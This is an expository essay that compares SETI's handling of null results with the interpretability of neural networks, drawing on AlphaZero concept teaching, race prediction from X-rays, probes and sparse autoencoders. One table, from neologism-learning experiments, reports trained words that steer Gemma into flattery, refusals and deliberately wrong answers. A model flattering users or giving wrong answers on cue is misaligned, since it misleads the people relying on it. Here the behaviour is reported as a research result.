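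In Margot's search, *η* was 94 percent. He concludes that fewer than about one star in 16,000 within 20,000 light years has a detectable transmitter, by his search's standards, that beams at Earth continuously. For transmitters that beam at Earth a tenth of the time, the limit would be ten times weaker.

The limit also depends on the strength of the transmitter and on the analysts' choices. *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (2026) reports that fewer than 0.015 percent of the stars in its main sample have a steady transmitter above a certain strength. For transmitters a hundred times weaker, the limit rises to 5.3 percent. One detection survived the astronomers' tests, and they counted it as a possible transmitter when they set these limits. They disclose that they chose one of their criteria for excluding stars after looking at the detections, and that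 the main limit would be about twice as high without that criterion.

### Planting signals to see what a search would catch

To measure *η*, researchers add artificial signals to their data and count how many the search recovers. SETI@home, which analysed recordings made at the Arecibo telescope between 2006 and 2020 on several hundred thousand volunteers' home computers, calls these signals "birdies".

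The volunteers' computers found about 12 billion brief excesses of radio power. The project's software removed those that looked like human interference and grouped the rest into about 20 million candidates, ranked by how unlikely they were to be noise. People had time to inspect only about 1,000. They could therefore miss a real signal in the recordings because the interference filter deleted it or because it ranked too low. Anderson and colleagues added the birdies, which are artificial test signals, before the filtering stage so that they could be lost in the same two ways. They counted a birdie as found only if it would have ranked among the top 1,000, and they kept the share of birdie detections that the filters deleted below about 10 percent.

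Injecting artificial signals is most informative when they are close to the weakest a search can detect. In *A Search for Technosignatures Around 31 Sun-like Stars* (2020), astronomers injected 20,000 signals, half exactly at their detection threshold and half twice as strong. They recorded whether the software found each signal and, separately, whether a filter correctly judged which direction it came from. The second check matters because a search can find a signal and then discard it as interference.

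These tests sometimes show that a program detects certain signals poorly. *The Breakthrough Listen Search for Intelligent Life* (2023) describes tests of turboSETI, the program that Breakthrough Listen uses to find signals whose frequency drifts. When a signal drifts across several frequency channels between one reading and the next, the program's efficiency is inversely proportional to the number of channels, so a signal spread over ten channels gets about a tenth of the peak efficiency.

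A recovery rate applies only to the kind of signal that somebody thought to inject. The SETI@home birdies imitated continuous narrowband signals, so they did not measure how well the project would have found pulses, which it was also looking for. Wright and colleagues mention stranger possibilities, such as a message in a property of light that no instrument records. Astronomers would miss such a message even if a telescope collected the light.

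### Two signals that looked artificial

In 1967 Jocelyn Bell, a graduate student at Cambridge, noticed odd "scruff" on the charts from a new radio telescope. A faster recorder showed pulses about 1.3 seconds apart, more regular than any known object in the sky could produce. *The SETI Episode in the 1967 Discovery of Pulsars* (Penny, 2013) reconstructs the following weeks, when the group half-jokingly called the source "Little Green Men" and its leaders discussed how they would announce an alien civilization.

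Bell's supervisor, Antony Hewish, reasoned that aliens would probably live on a planet, and that the planet's motion around its star would make the pulses arrive alternately early and late. He timed the pulses for several weeks and found no such pattern. Bell meanwhile found a second source in another part of the sky, and thought it very unlikely that two groups of aliens would signal to Earth at the same time on the same improbable frequency. A colleague showed that gas between the stars could account for some of the signal's other oddities. On Penny's timeline, the group dropped the alien hypothesis in the first week of January 1968, and Hewish thought of a neutron star, the collapsed core of a dead star, only in the middle of the month. For about a week in between, they were content to leave the signal unexplained.

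The strongest recent candidate took much longer to resolve. On 29 April 2019 the Parkes telescope in Australia recorded a signal near 982 megahertz, now known as BLC1, while observing Proxima Centauri, the star nearest to the sun. In *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1*, Sheikh, Smith and colleagues (2021) explain why it was interesting. It was less than 4 hertz wide, narrower than the signal from any known natural source. Its frequency drifted smoothly, as it would if the transmitter were on a rotating or orbiting body. It lasted about five hours, and it seemed to disappear whenever the telescope turned from the star to a reference object. Interference from a nearby device usually appears wherever the telescope points, so checking whether a signal disappears in this way eliminates nearly everything that turboSETI flags.

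Sheikh and colleagues first confirmed that the telescope had been working. They found no registered transmitter at that frequency in Australia, where the surrounding band is for aircraft. They calculated how the signal would have drifted if it had come from a car, an aeroplane, a satellite or a space probe, and none of these matched the observed drift. An asteroid had passed within a degree of the star during the observation, but a signal from a transmitter on it would have drifted in the opposite direction. They observed the star again in November 2020 and for several days in 2021, but did not detect the signal again.

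Sheikh and colleagues had by then eliminated every individual transmitter they could think of. They settled the matter by searching the same day's recordings for signals at other frequencies that drifted in proportion to BLC1. They found 111, of which 36 closely resembled it, and a further search found 27 mirror images that drifted the other way. All of these lookalikes also appeared when the telescope pointed away from the star, so they were interference. BLC1 and three of the lookalikes were separated by multiples of about 2 megahertz, which points to a clock oscillator in an electronic device. Sheikh and colleagues concluded that BLC1 arose when signals from human devices mixed, and that its strength happened to rise and fall in step with the telescope's schedule.

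The software had found the 111 other signals at the start, correctly classified them as interference, and discarded them, but together they were the evidence that explained BLC1. Sheikh and colleagues never identified the devices responsible, but they could still answer their original question of whether the signal came from Earth.

The investigation produced a ten-step checklist for future candidates. Earlier programmes had relied mostly on repeating the observation, which would not have been enough here because silence the second time fits both passing interference and a distant transmitter that has stopped.

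### Aliens of the gaps

A less careful team might have announced a discovery once it had ruled out every human transmitter on its list. *Deconstructing Alien Hunting* (2023) compares this kind of inference to the "God of the gaps", the argument that whatever science can't explain must be the work of God. To identify aliens by elimination, astronomers would need to know everything that can happen in a universe without aliens, and both the pulsars and BLC1 showed that they don't.

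*The Beginning and the End* (2013) describes two opposite errors. One is to assume that a puzzling phenomenon is artificial until somebody proves otherwise, which "explains nothing and anything at the same time". The other is to assume just as uncritically that it is natural. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) calls the second attitude "nature-of-the-gaps" and points out that someone who held it could never count any anomaly as alien. *One of Everything* (2020) notes that anomalies that prompted talk of alien engineering have so far turned out to have natural explanations. This record is a good reason to expect a natural explanation for the next anomaly, but that expectation must remain open to contrary evidence.

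Searching for anomalies can still be worthwhile. *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) notes that such a search is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to guess what alien technology looks like. It adds that searching for what we don't understand means searching for the unusual, which may have nothing to do with technology.

A similar error appears in arguments about AI. Someone who says "Nobody can explain this refusal, so it comes from a kind of thinking beyond ours" treats the lack of an explanation as evidence of a profound mind. Someone who says "Every refusal has a simple explanation, and we just have to keep looking" makes the opposite error if no number of failed searches would change their mind.

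### Scales and rules for announcing a discovery

Astronomers have also tried to grade claims, so that the public doesn't mistake an odd observation for the discovery of aliens. *Recommendations from the Ad Hoc Committee on SETI Nomenclature* (2018) defines the Rio Scale as the credibility of a claim multiplied by the importance of its consequences. Sheikh and colleagues scored BLC1 on a revised version. The consequences of a transmitter at the nearest star earned a 7, but the chance that the signal was interstellar came to 0.00001, so the product was effectively zero. They complained that the scale could not distinguish a signal that deserved two years of work from one that deserved none, and proposed a new scale, perhaps a logarithmic one.

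The Confidence of Life Detection scale has seven levels, from a first hint to confirmation. Researchers must rule out false positives at some levels and confirm predictions at others. *Life on the Edge* (2025) applies the scale to reports of phosphine, a gas that living things produce on Earth, in the atmosphere of Venus. The paper warns that lay readers may mistake confidence that the gas is there for confidence that something alive made it.

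SETI's rules for announcing a discovery date from 1989. *K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life* (2025), which assesses a claim about a distant planet, notes that the wider search for life later built on them. The current version, the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), is dated 1 June 2026 and replaces a version from 2010. The SETI Institute (2026) published the announcement four days later.

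The declaration asks discoverers to make every effort to verify a candidate before they claim a detection, ideally with several observatories, more than one organisation, and different instruments and methods. It warns that verification may take a long time and may never give a definite answer. Researchers don't have to disclose their checks until they have confirmed a discovery. If a candidate they have already reported turns out not to be extraterrestrial, they should say so promptly and clearly. They should label speculation as speculation, submit the verification report to peer review with the underlying data, and store the data in at least two places.

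Nobody can enforce these principles. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025), in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols*, explain that the drafting group chose to treat them as the field's shared responsibility rather than ask institutions to sign. The declaration focuses on claims of detection. When searches find nothing, SETI relies on publishing upper limits.

### The same two inferences about a network

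An astronomer can't travel to Proxima Centauri, make a transmitter repeat itself, or alter a signal at its source to see what changes. Someone who holds the weights of the bank's network can do the equivalent of all three. She can rerun the refused application, run it again with different debts, record every activation, and switch off any unit. Distance and noise account for much of the silence in SETI, but they don't limit her. Her remaining difficulty is working out what billions of numbers mean. An applicant who has only the refusal letter is in a position closer to the astronomer's.

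Because researchers have access to the network, a thorough search of it can have a much higher probability of detection than a search of the sky. When it does, a failed search is stronger evidence that the thing sought is absent, which should worry anyone optimistic about finding it.

In SETI, the bold claim is that a mind is present, and nobody may announce one based on a null result. In AI, everyone agrees that the bank's network computes something, so the bold claim is that no one can understand it. People regularly infer this from a null result alone. They should therefore be as cautious about announcing that a search in AI has failed for good as SETI researchers are about announcing a detection.

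Researchers can apply injection directly to neural networks by planting a mechanism in one. An analyst can then try her method on a network whose correct explanation she already knows, a test called a *positive control*.

Upper limits are harder to apply to AI systems. Suppose an auditor picks 300 of the bank's refusals at random, checks whether each one rests on a simple rule about at most three facts in the application, and finds no such rule. Her method found 80 percent of the rules of this kind that were planted to test it. By the rule of three, fewer than 3 / (300 × 0.8), or about 1.3 percent, of the bank's refusals rest on such a rule. That limit would be worth publishing, though it doesn't cover rules that use four facts. It also assumes that real rules resemble the planted ones and that the method's misses are independent. Misses are close to independent in a survey of separate stars,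 but not across 300 decisions by a single network.

The investigation of BLC1 suggests three further practices. An analyst who cannot explain a refusal should look for other applications that produce a similar pattern inside the network, including approvals and cases she had set aside as uninteresting. A second team should try a different method. If someone later explains a decision the bank had called inexplicable, the bank should correct its letter as clearly as it made the original claim.

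SETI relied for decades on repeating observations. Repetition is of little use in studying a neural network, because the same input and settings will normally produce the same numbers. A repeat run confirms that the equipment works, but the analyst has to change something, such as the input, to learn more.

The idea of a searched fraction doesn't carry over to AI systems either. Radio signals have a frequency and a direction, which astronomers can measure and mark off as searched. Nobody has a comparable list of dimensions for possible explanations, so it isn't clear what it would mean to have examined some percentage of them. The closest parallel is modulation, the dimension that Wright and colleagues could not put on a scale. An analyst studying a network faces almost entirely that kind of problem, because she already has all the numbers and lacks only the right way to read them. She can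 rule out the readings she has thought of, but to call the network unknowable, she would also have to rule out readings that depend on concepts nobody has formed yet. The philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that anyone could have good grounds for a similar claim, that something is a language but can't be translated.

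## Whether machines have concepts that humans cannot learn

An analyst trying to interpret the numbers in the bank's network might need concepts that no human could learn. Philosophers argued about whether such concepts exist, and how anyone would find out, long before today's networks. More recently, researchers have looked for unfamiliar concepts inside machines and tried to teach them to people.

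### Concepts that may be closed to us

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave a standard definition in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). A kind of mind is *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if it cannot grasp that property or theory through any of its ways of forming concepts. Monkeys can understand things that rats can't, and humans can understand things that monkeys can't. Closure is a fact about the mind, so rats' inability to grasp prime numbers doesn't make prime numbers mysterious in themselves.

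McGinn's main example is the link between the brain and consciousness. He thinks that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but that we cannot form a concept of it. We learn about consciousness through introspection and about the brain through the senses, but neither faculty tells us about both. He argues that reasoning from what we observe in brains leads only to more properties of the same kind. That claim is doubtful, since physicists have often inferred things very unlike anything they had observed. But McGinn at least names the human faculties that fall short and says why, whereas the bank's letter to the refused applicant did neither.

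Thomas Nagel argues in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that humans may never be able to understand some of reality. People with a permanent mental age of nine cannot understand general relativity. If they were the only people, the theory would still be true, and they would be wrong to conclude that they could understand everything. Some more capable being may likewise understand things that we cannot. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), Nagel suggests that there could be facts humans would never comprehend even if the species lasted forever.

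This is a good case for the possibility of closed concepts, and it would be odd if human minds had no limits. However, it gives us no way to tell which concepts are closed. The nine-year-olds in Nagel's example could not tell a theory they would never understand from one they had not yet worked out.

### Davidson and Deutsch against closure

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Donald Davidson ties having a set of concepts to having a language, so that creatures with wholly different concepts from ours would speak a language we could not translate. But he argues that to recognise noises as a language, we need reason to think the speakers are asserting, asking or denying things. That requires some idea of what they believe and mean, which is already the beginning of a translation. Evidence that none of the noises could be translated would therefore also be evidence that they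 weren't speech.

Davidson imagines that we can translate Saturnian, and that the Saturnians tell us they can translate Plutonian, which we cannot. Their report would seem to be good evidence of an untranslatable language, but he says we would start to wonder whether we had translated the Saturnians correctly. The same doubt would arise if one AI system told us that it understood another system's reasoning but could not convey it to us.

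He also discusses languages that we can translate only in part. To make sense of a speaker, we have to assume that we agree about most things. If we then fail to translate one of the speaker's sentences, we can't sharply distinguish a difference in concepts from a difference in opinions.

Nagel objects that Davidson makes what exists depend on what we could recognise. That seems right about what exists, but anyone who claims that a network's concepts are beyond us needs evidence, and Davidson's argument is about evidence. His argument has a different weakness when applied to machines. We can tell that a chess program is good at chess because it wins, without interpreting anything inside it, so we can have grounds for thinking that its activations carry useful information before we have translated any of them. Davidson's argument works better against the idea that a network's reasoning is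 entirely foreign. If nothing inside the bank's network corresponded to anything we recognise, and its forecasts were also poor, we would have little reason to call what it does reasoning.

Learning a concept is also different from translating it. Children learn their first language without translating it into another. People might likewise be able to learn a concept from examples even if no present human language has an equivalent for it.

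The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers". One argument for this view comes from computer science. Given enough time and memory, a universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, and so can a patient person with pencil and paper. If understanding is a kind of computation, then other minds can differ from ours in speed and memory, but we could eventually understand anything they can, with the right aids.

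A person can follow every step of a computation without understanding it, as Creel's observer does when tracing an image through a network. So Deutsch's argument needs the human ability to *explain* to be universal, and the universality of computation doesn't establish that by itself. Even if he is right, some explanations might take longer than anyone could spend on them. His argument would defeat the claim that humans can't possibly understand an AI's reasoning, but not the claim that understanding it is impractical.

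### Alien concepts and explanatory optimism

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies this dispute to neural networks. It compares the set of concepts a machine can understand with the set a human interpreter can understand. Some machine concepts will fall outside the human set, but humans may come to understand many of these through effort, a good translation or a good explanation. *Alien concepts* are those that matter to the machine's computation and that humans could not come to understand even with that effort and help.

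If a network depends heavily on alien concepts, interpretability research on it will fail however good the tools become. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the opposite hypothesis the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It applies to an intelligence that has "implicit explanatory knowledge" and belongs to some "explanatory complexity class". The strong version holds that humans can understand *everything* important for the behaviour of such an intelligence, and the weak version that they can understand *most* of its important behaviour. Both assume that humans have enough time, concise explanations, memory devices and other cognitive tools.

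The principle is a conjecture, and its proposers give no arguments for its truth. They say that interpretability researchers should consider changing direction if somebody disproves the weak version. They also leave the definition of an explanatory complexity class to future work, which is a serious gap. Until somebody defines the classes, a defender of the principle can assign any network that resists explanation to a higher class than ours.

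The condition about explanatory knowledge also matters because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, networks may memorise answers or rely on bags of faulty heuristics. If the bank's refusals rest on accidental correlations, the principle may not cover them, and they could be very hard to understand even if they involve no alien concepts.

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how far human and machine concepts overlap. They gave language models descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the word. With 24 worked examples, LLaMA3-70B gave exactly the right word about 89 percent of the time. They then used the model's activations to estimate how similar pairs of concepts were. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.78 with people's ratings, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs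 in the same order. An older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers reached 0.46.

Xu and colleagues also found that the more capable models arranged these concepts similarly to one another. This makes a wholesale mismatch between human and machine concepts unlikely, at least for everyday objects and language models trained on human text. But people already had a word for every concept in the test, so the test could not have detected a concept that humans lack.

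### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

A game is a better place to look for such concepts. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became much stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that human players had not found, and tried to teach them to four of the best players in the world.

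They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can pass on to another, who can use it to solve a new problem. They assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. At one layer, AlphaZero's response to a position is a list of 16,384 numbers. A *concept vector* is a list of weights of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

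To find these vectors, Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's search, which explores many possible continuations before choosing a move. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it judged worse. For each comparison, they looked for a vector *v* that satisfied

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step, where *z*⁺ is the network's response to a position in the preferred line and *z*⁻ its response to the matching position in a worse line. In other words, the concept had to be at least as present in the line that AlphaZero chose. For plans that *avoid* something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. The method also favours vectors with few non-zero entries, to leave out irrelevant information.

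The researchers searched only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. This makes the concept more likely to be advanced.

They first tried the method on ideas that already had human labels, as a positive control. The inequality held in about 92 percent of unseen cases for standard strategic themes, at the layer they mainly used, but in only 76 percent for concepts taken from Stockfish, another chess program. When they shifted the network's activations in the direction of a theme's vector, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme, which is evidence that the network uses these directions and doesn't merely contain them.

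Two filters then removed most of the candidates:

- **Teachability.** AlphaZero taught each concept to an earlier version of itself that seldom chose the right moves in positions illustrating the concept. The student trained on some of these positions and took a test on others. Schut and colleagues compared its progress with that of a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.
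- **Novelty.** They recorded AlphaZero's activations on 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This removed 27.1 percent of the remainder.

About 17 out of 1,000 candidate vectors would survive both filters. The novelty filter compares the positions that arise in two sets of games, so it can't exclude an idea that some human players know but seldom get to use.

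The grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and part of its calculations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report the scores anonymously and as percentages, from which the number of puzzles can be calculated.

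| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's play | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

In total, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 52 after. All four improved, but one of them by only one puzzle. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved about one time in sixteen. The puzzles in the last round were also different from those in the first, so they may have been easier.

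The study had no control group of grandmasters. Schut and colleagues ran the comparison with random positions only on the student network, so it is unclear what the grandmasters learned. According to the paper, AlphaZero generally plays on both sides of the board at once, and it gives less weight than humans do to losing pieces and more to space and activity. A grandmaster who picked up these general habits might do better on any puzzle taken from AlphaZero's games without having learned the particular concept.

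Other researchers have used suitable controls in chess. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes teaching people two basic tactics, forks and pins, with useful explanations, placebo explanations or none. A repeat of the AlphaZero study could give some grandmasters AlphaZero's calculations for unrelated positions as a placebo.

The players' comments are in some ways better evidence than their scores. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved its bishop to a square where it provoked a pawn move, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had originally chosen. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster explained that the seemingly wasted bishop move was useful because the pawn move spoiled one of Black's plans and gave White a target to attack. This player had solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the lesson and solved two of four afterwards.

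Another grandmaster, who was taught a different concept, found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in a later puzzle. Schut and colleagues conclude that this player probably didn't learn the concept, which they suggest may be inherently difficult and need more examples. Some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another one, which counted as a failure even though they had seen the idea.

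*AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research by Shin and colleagues, which found that human Go play improved after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Improvement across a whole profession is encouraging, though some of it could come from players copying good moves without knowing why they are good.

### New words for machine concepts

Chess players could learn from AlphaZero's moves without names for its concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people will need new words for machine concepts. They point out that when we call part of a network a "sentiment" detector, we are tempted to assume that it tracks what we mean by sentiment, whereas a new word would remind us that it may not.

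They consider the objection that existing words are enough because we could always give a longer description. They reply that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine with other ideas, as we would find if we had no word for "house". They accept that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, so despite the title, their case for new words is mostly about convenience. They also call the AlphaZero concepts "alien, but learnable", which would be a contradiction in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense of "alien".

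Another objection is that machine concepts will come to match ours as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap to widen instead, because superhuman systems will do things we don't yet know how to do. They may well be right, but their prediction concerns what people will know at a given time, not what they can learn.

A language model turns every word into a list of numbers before processing it. To create a new word, the researchers give it its own list and adjust only those numbers until using the word in a request produces the intended kind of answer. In one experiment, they tried to capture what the model Gemma counts as a good answer. Gemma wrote and scored several answers to each question, and the researchers trained the new word on the best and worst. When they then used the word to ask for "extremely good" answers, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared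 with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not good" ones. The difference is modest, and the experiment didn't test whether a person could learn to predict which answers Gemma would prefer.

In a later paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple properties of an answer and asked Gemma what each word meant. A second model, Gemini, condensed Gemma's replies into a definition. To check the definition, they substituted it for the new word in a request and tested whether Gemma's answers changed in the same way. The scores below show how far the word and its definition each moved Gemma from its normal behaviour (0 percent) towards the behaviour in the training examples (100 percent).

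| What the word was trained to produce | New word | Its definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% |
| Average | 92% | 83% |

Hewitt and colleagues set no threshold for success. In five of the seven cases, the definition worked about as well as the word or better. It fell somewhat short for refusals and clearly failed for the use of "like". Single-word synonyms did much worse. The first synonym Gemma gave closed 25 percent of the gap on average.

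A definition can score highly without being accurate. The definition for wrong answers, for example, included instructions to give random words or strings of characters, among other things. Following them produces bad answers, but they are a crude account of what being wrong involves. Gemma's replies may also have displayed the trained behaviour, so Gemini could have worked out part of a definition from that behaviour rather than from what Gemma said about the word.

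A machine's association can be baffling and still easy to learn. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. When researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of Gemini's answers from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms". People would be unlikely to guess that "lack" means "brief" to these models, but they can learn it by being told. The effect is still unexplained.

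Humans already knew all seven properties, so these experiments test the method more than the limits of human understanding. Hewitt and colleagues also trained a word for something closer to a machine's own concept: answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma succeeded 67 percent of the time when given the word, and 28 percent when given a few examples instead. This shows one model learning from another, but a person would still have to learn to recognise such answers before it became a human concept.

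### Reading race from X-rays

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) seemed to show that networks could detect something in medical scans that experts could not. The researchers trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from their scans alone, which radiologists widely believed to be almost impossible. They measured success by the chance that a network gives a higher score to a random patient from a group than to a random patient outside it, where guessing would give 0.5. The networks reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

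Gichoya and colleagues then looked for the cue the networks were using. Body-mass index alone scored only 0.55. Patients' diagnoses scored at most 0.61, as did breast density combined with age. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body size reached 0.65. The networks still did well after the researchers removed bone-density information, and when all the images came from one hospital or one type of machine.

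Removing parts of the image didn't isolate the cue either. In most cases, a ninth of the X-ray gave almost the same result as the whole. The networks also did well on images filtered to leave only fine texture, in which people couldn't make out any anatomy. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that a combination of the factors they tested might account for part of the result, but they could not identify any specific feature of the images that explained it.

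The study had precedents. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* mentions earlier networks that predicted smoking status and blood pressure from retinal photographs, and patients' pain from knee X-rays.

Later work has traced part of the signal to how hospitals X-rayed patients rather than to the patients' bodies. William Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that the way technicians had taken and processed the images affected the networks' predictions. This effect partly reflected biases in the original clinical data.

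Familiar measurements also carry some of the information about race. *An Investigation into Race Bias in Random Forest Models* predicted whether a patient was Black or white from human-designed features of breast MRI scans, such as measures of volume, with 60 to 70 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. Doctors understand each of these measurements, even if they had never thought of combining them to predict race.

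In *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*, a network trained to predict race from mammograms scored 0.95, above the 0.81 of the 2022 study. Networks adapted from ones that measured breast density scored about 0.8. Features useful for judging density therefore seem to carry much, but not all, of the signal.

Engineers can also weaken the signal without fully understanding it. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that altering images during training and testing to disguise demographic information made race harder for AI to detect.

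The cues identified in these studies don't fully account for the highest scores in 2022, so part of the result remains unexplained. The result is still weak evidence of a concept humans cannot learn. The networks predicted a human category, which patients had written on a form. People could not see the cues, but some of them turned out to be ordinary. A faint pattern spread across a whole image may be invisible to the eye but easy to understand once measured. The 2022 experiments tested networks and statistical models, and did not test whether radiologists could learn the task with practice.

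### What success and failure at teaching show

If one person learns a machine's concept, the claim that no human could learn it is false. That doesn't show that people can learn the machine's other concepts, particularly when researchers chose which ones to teach. In the AlphaZero study, researchers discarded nearly all the candidate concepts before any grandmaster saw a puzzle. Many of them may have been useless outside one position, and some may have been good ideas that the student network couldn't learn. The results therefore don't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts humans could learn.

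A failed lesson is harder to interpret. The vector may not have captured a real concept, the examples may have been poor, or the pupil may have needed much more time. As with any null result, its weight as evidence depends on the detection probability, which here is the chance that the lesson would have worked if the concept were learnable. Researchers could estimate this chance by using the same kind of lesson to teach concepts known to be learnable by people.

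A failed lesson usually shows only that humans do not have a concept yet. To show that they cannot learn it, researchers would need to fail to teach it to many pupils, using different methods and plenty of time, while succeeding with known concepts of similar difficulty. They would also need to explain why human minds can't acquire it, as McGinn tried to do for consciousness. Difficulty alone is poor evidence, because beginners could not learn most advanced mathematics from four examples either.

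People can learn from a machine's move without knowing why the machine chose it. The grandmaster who explained the bishop's detour gave a good reason for playing it, but AlphaZero may have chosen it for a different reason. To find out, researchers have to examine AlphaZero's computation.

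## Reading the computation inside a neural network

An explanation can predict every output of a network and still be wrong about how the network produces them. Suppose the bank has refused every applicant whose debts exceed half their income, and nobody else. The explanation "it compares debts with income" fits all of those decisions, but the network might instead rely on late payments that happen to go with heavy debts. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's too. Here, a *faithful explanation* means an explanatorily faithful one, which describes the computation the network actually performs.

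*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides the methods for finding such explanations into those that only observe a network and those that alter it. Different methods can miss an explanation for different reasons, so the meaning of a null result depends on the method used.

### Probes and patching

A *probe* tests whether a network's activations carry a particular piece of information. Suppose the analyst at the bank wants to know whether the loan network detects that an applicant is self-employed, which the form doesn't ask. She records the activations at one layer for some applicants she knows are self-employed and some she knows aren't. The simplest probe is the difference between the two groups' average activations. It scores a new applicant's activations with a weighted sum, as the concept vectors did for AlphaZero, and a high score suggests self-employment.

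If the scores separate the two groups, the information is present at that layer, but the network may not use it. If they don't, a weighted sum can't detect the information at that layer, but it could still be at another layer or stored in a more complicated way.

*Activation patching* tests whether the network uses the information. The analyst takes two applications that differ only in their debts, one that the network approves and one that it refuses. She runs the refused application again, replacing some of the activations at one layer with those from the approved one. If the decision flips, the copied activations carry the difference that mattered. If it doesn't, those activations may play no part in the decision, or another part of the network may supply the same information. In the second case, she would have to replace the activations in both parts at once to see any effect.

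The analyst needs a guess to test before she can use either method. She can't use a probe for self-employment to discover that the network represents something she hasn't thought of.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers would like to identify everything a network represents without first guessing what to look for. Examining single neurons doesn't work well, because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. A likely reason is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons that also help represent other concepts.

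A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to untangle this. They feed it a large collection of activations from the first network. For each list of activations *x*, it calculates the strengths *f*₁, *f*₂, … *f*ₙ of a large number of features, and then rebuilds the list by adding up the features' patterns in proportion to their strengths. If the rebuilt list is *x̂*, training minimises a loss that in its simplest form is

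‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ).

The first term is the squared error of the copy. Feature strengths cannot be negative, and the second term penalises their sum so that only a few features are active at once. The researchers choose *λ*, which sets the weight of the penalty.

The choice of *λ* affects how much goes unexplained. Suppose three features with a total strength of 6 can copy some activations with an error of 0.5, while twenty features with a total strength of 15 reduce the error to 0.1. With *λ* = 0.1, the losses are 1.1 and 1.6, so training favours the three features. With *λ* = 0.01, they are 0.56 and 0.25, so training favours the twenty. A shorter list of features is easier to read but leaves out more of what the network is doing.

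The features have no labels, so researchers name each one by reading the texts on which it is most active and working out what those texts have in common. If no feature seems to match a concept, the autoencoder may have too few features, its training text may have contained too few examples of the concept, or the concept may be split among narrower features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found this kind of splitting with a closely related tool. They wrote twelve prompts that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. The features tended to be narrower when the tool had more of them. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers have no principled way to decide which level of detail is right, and doubt that there has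 to be a right level.

### A network that adds by turning

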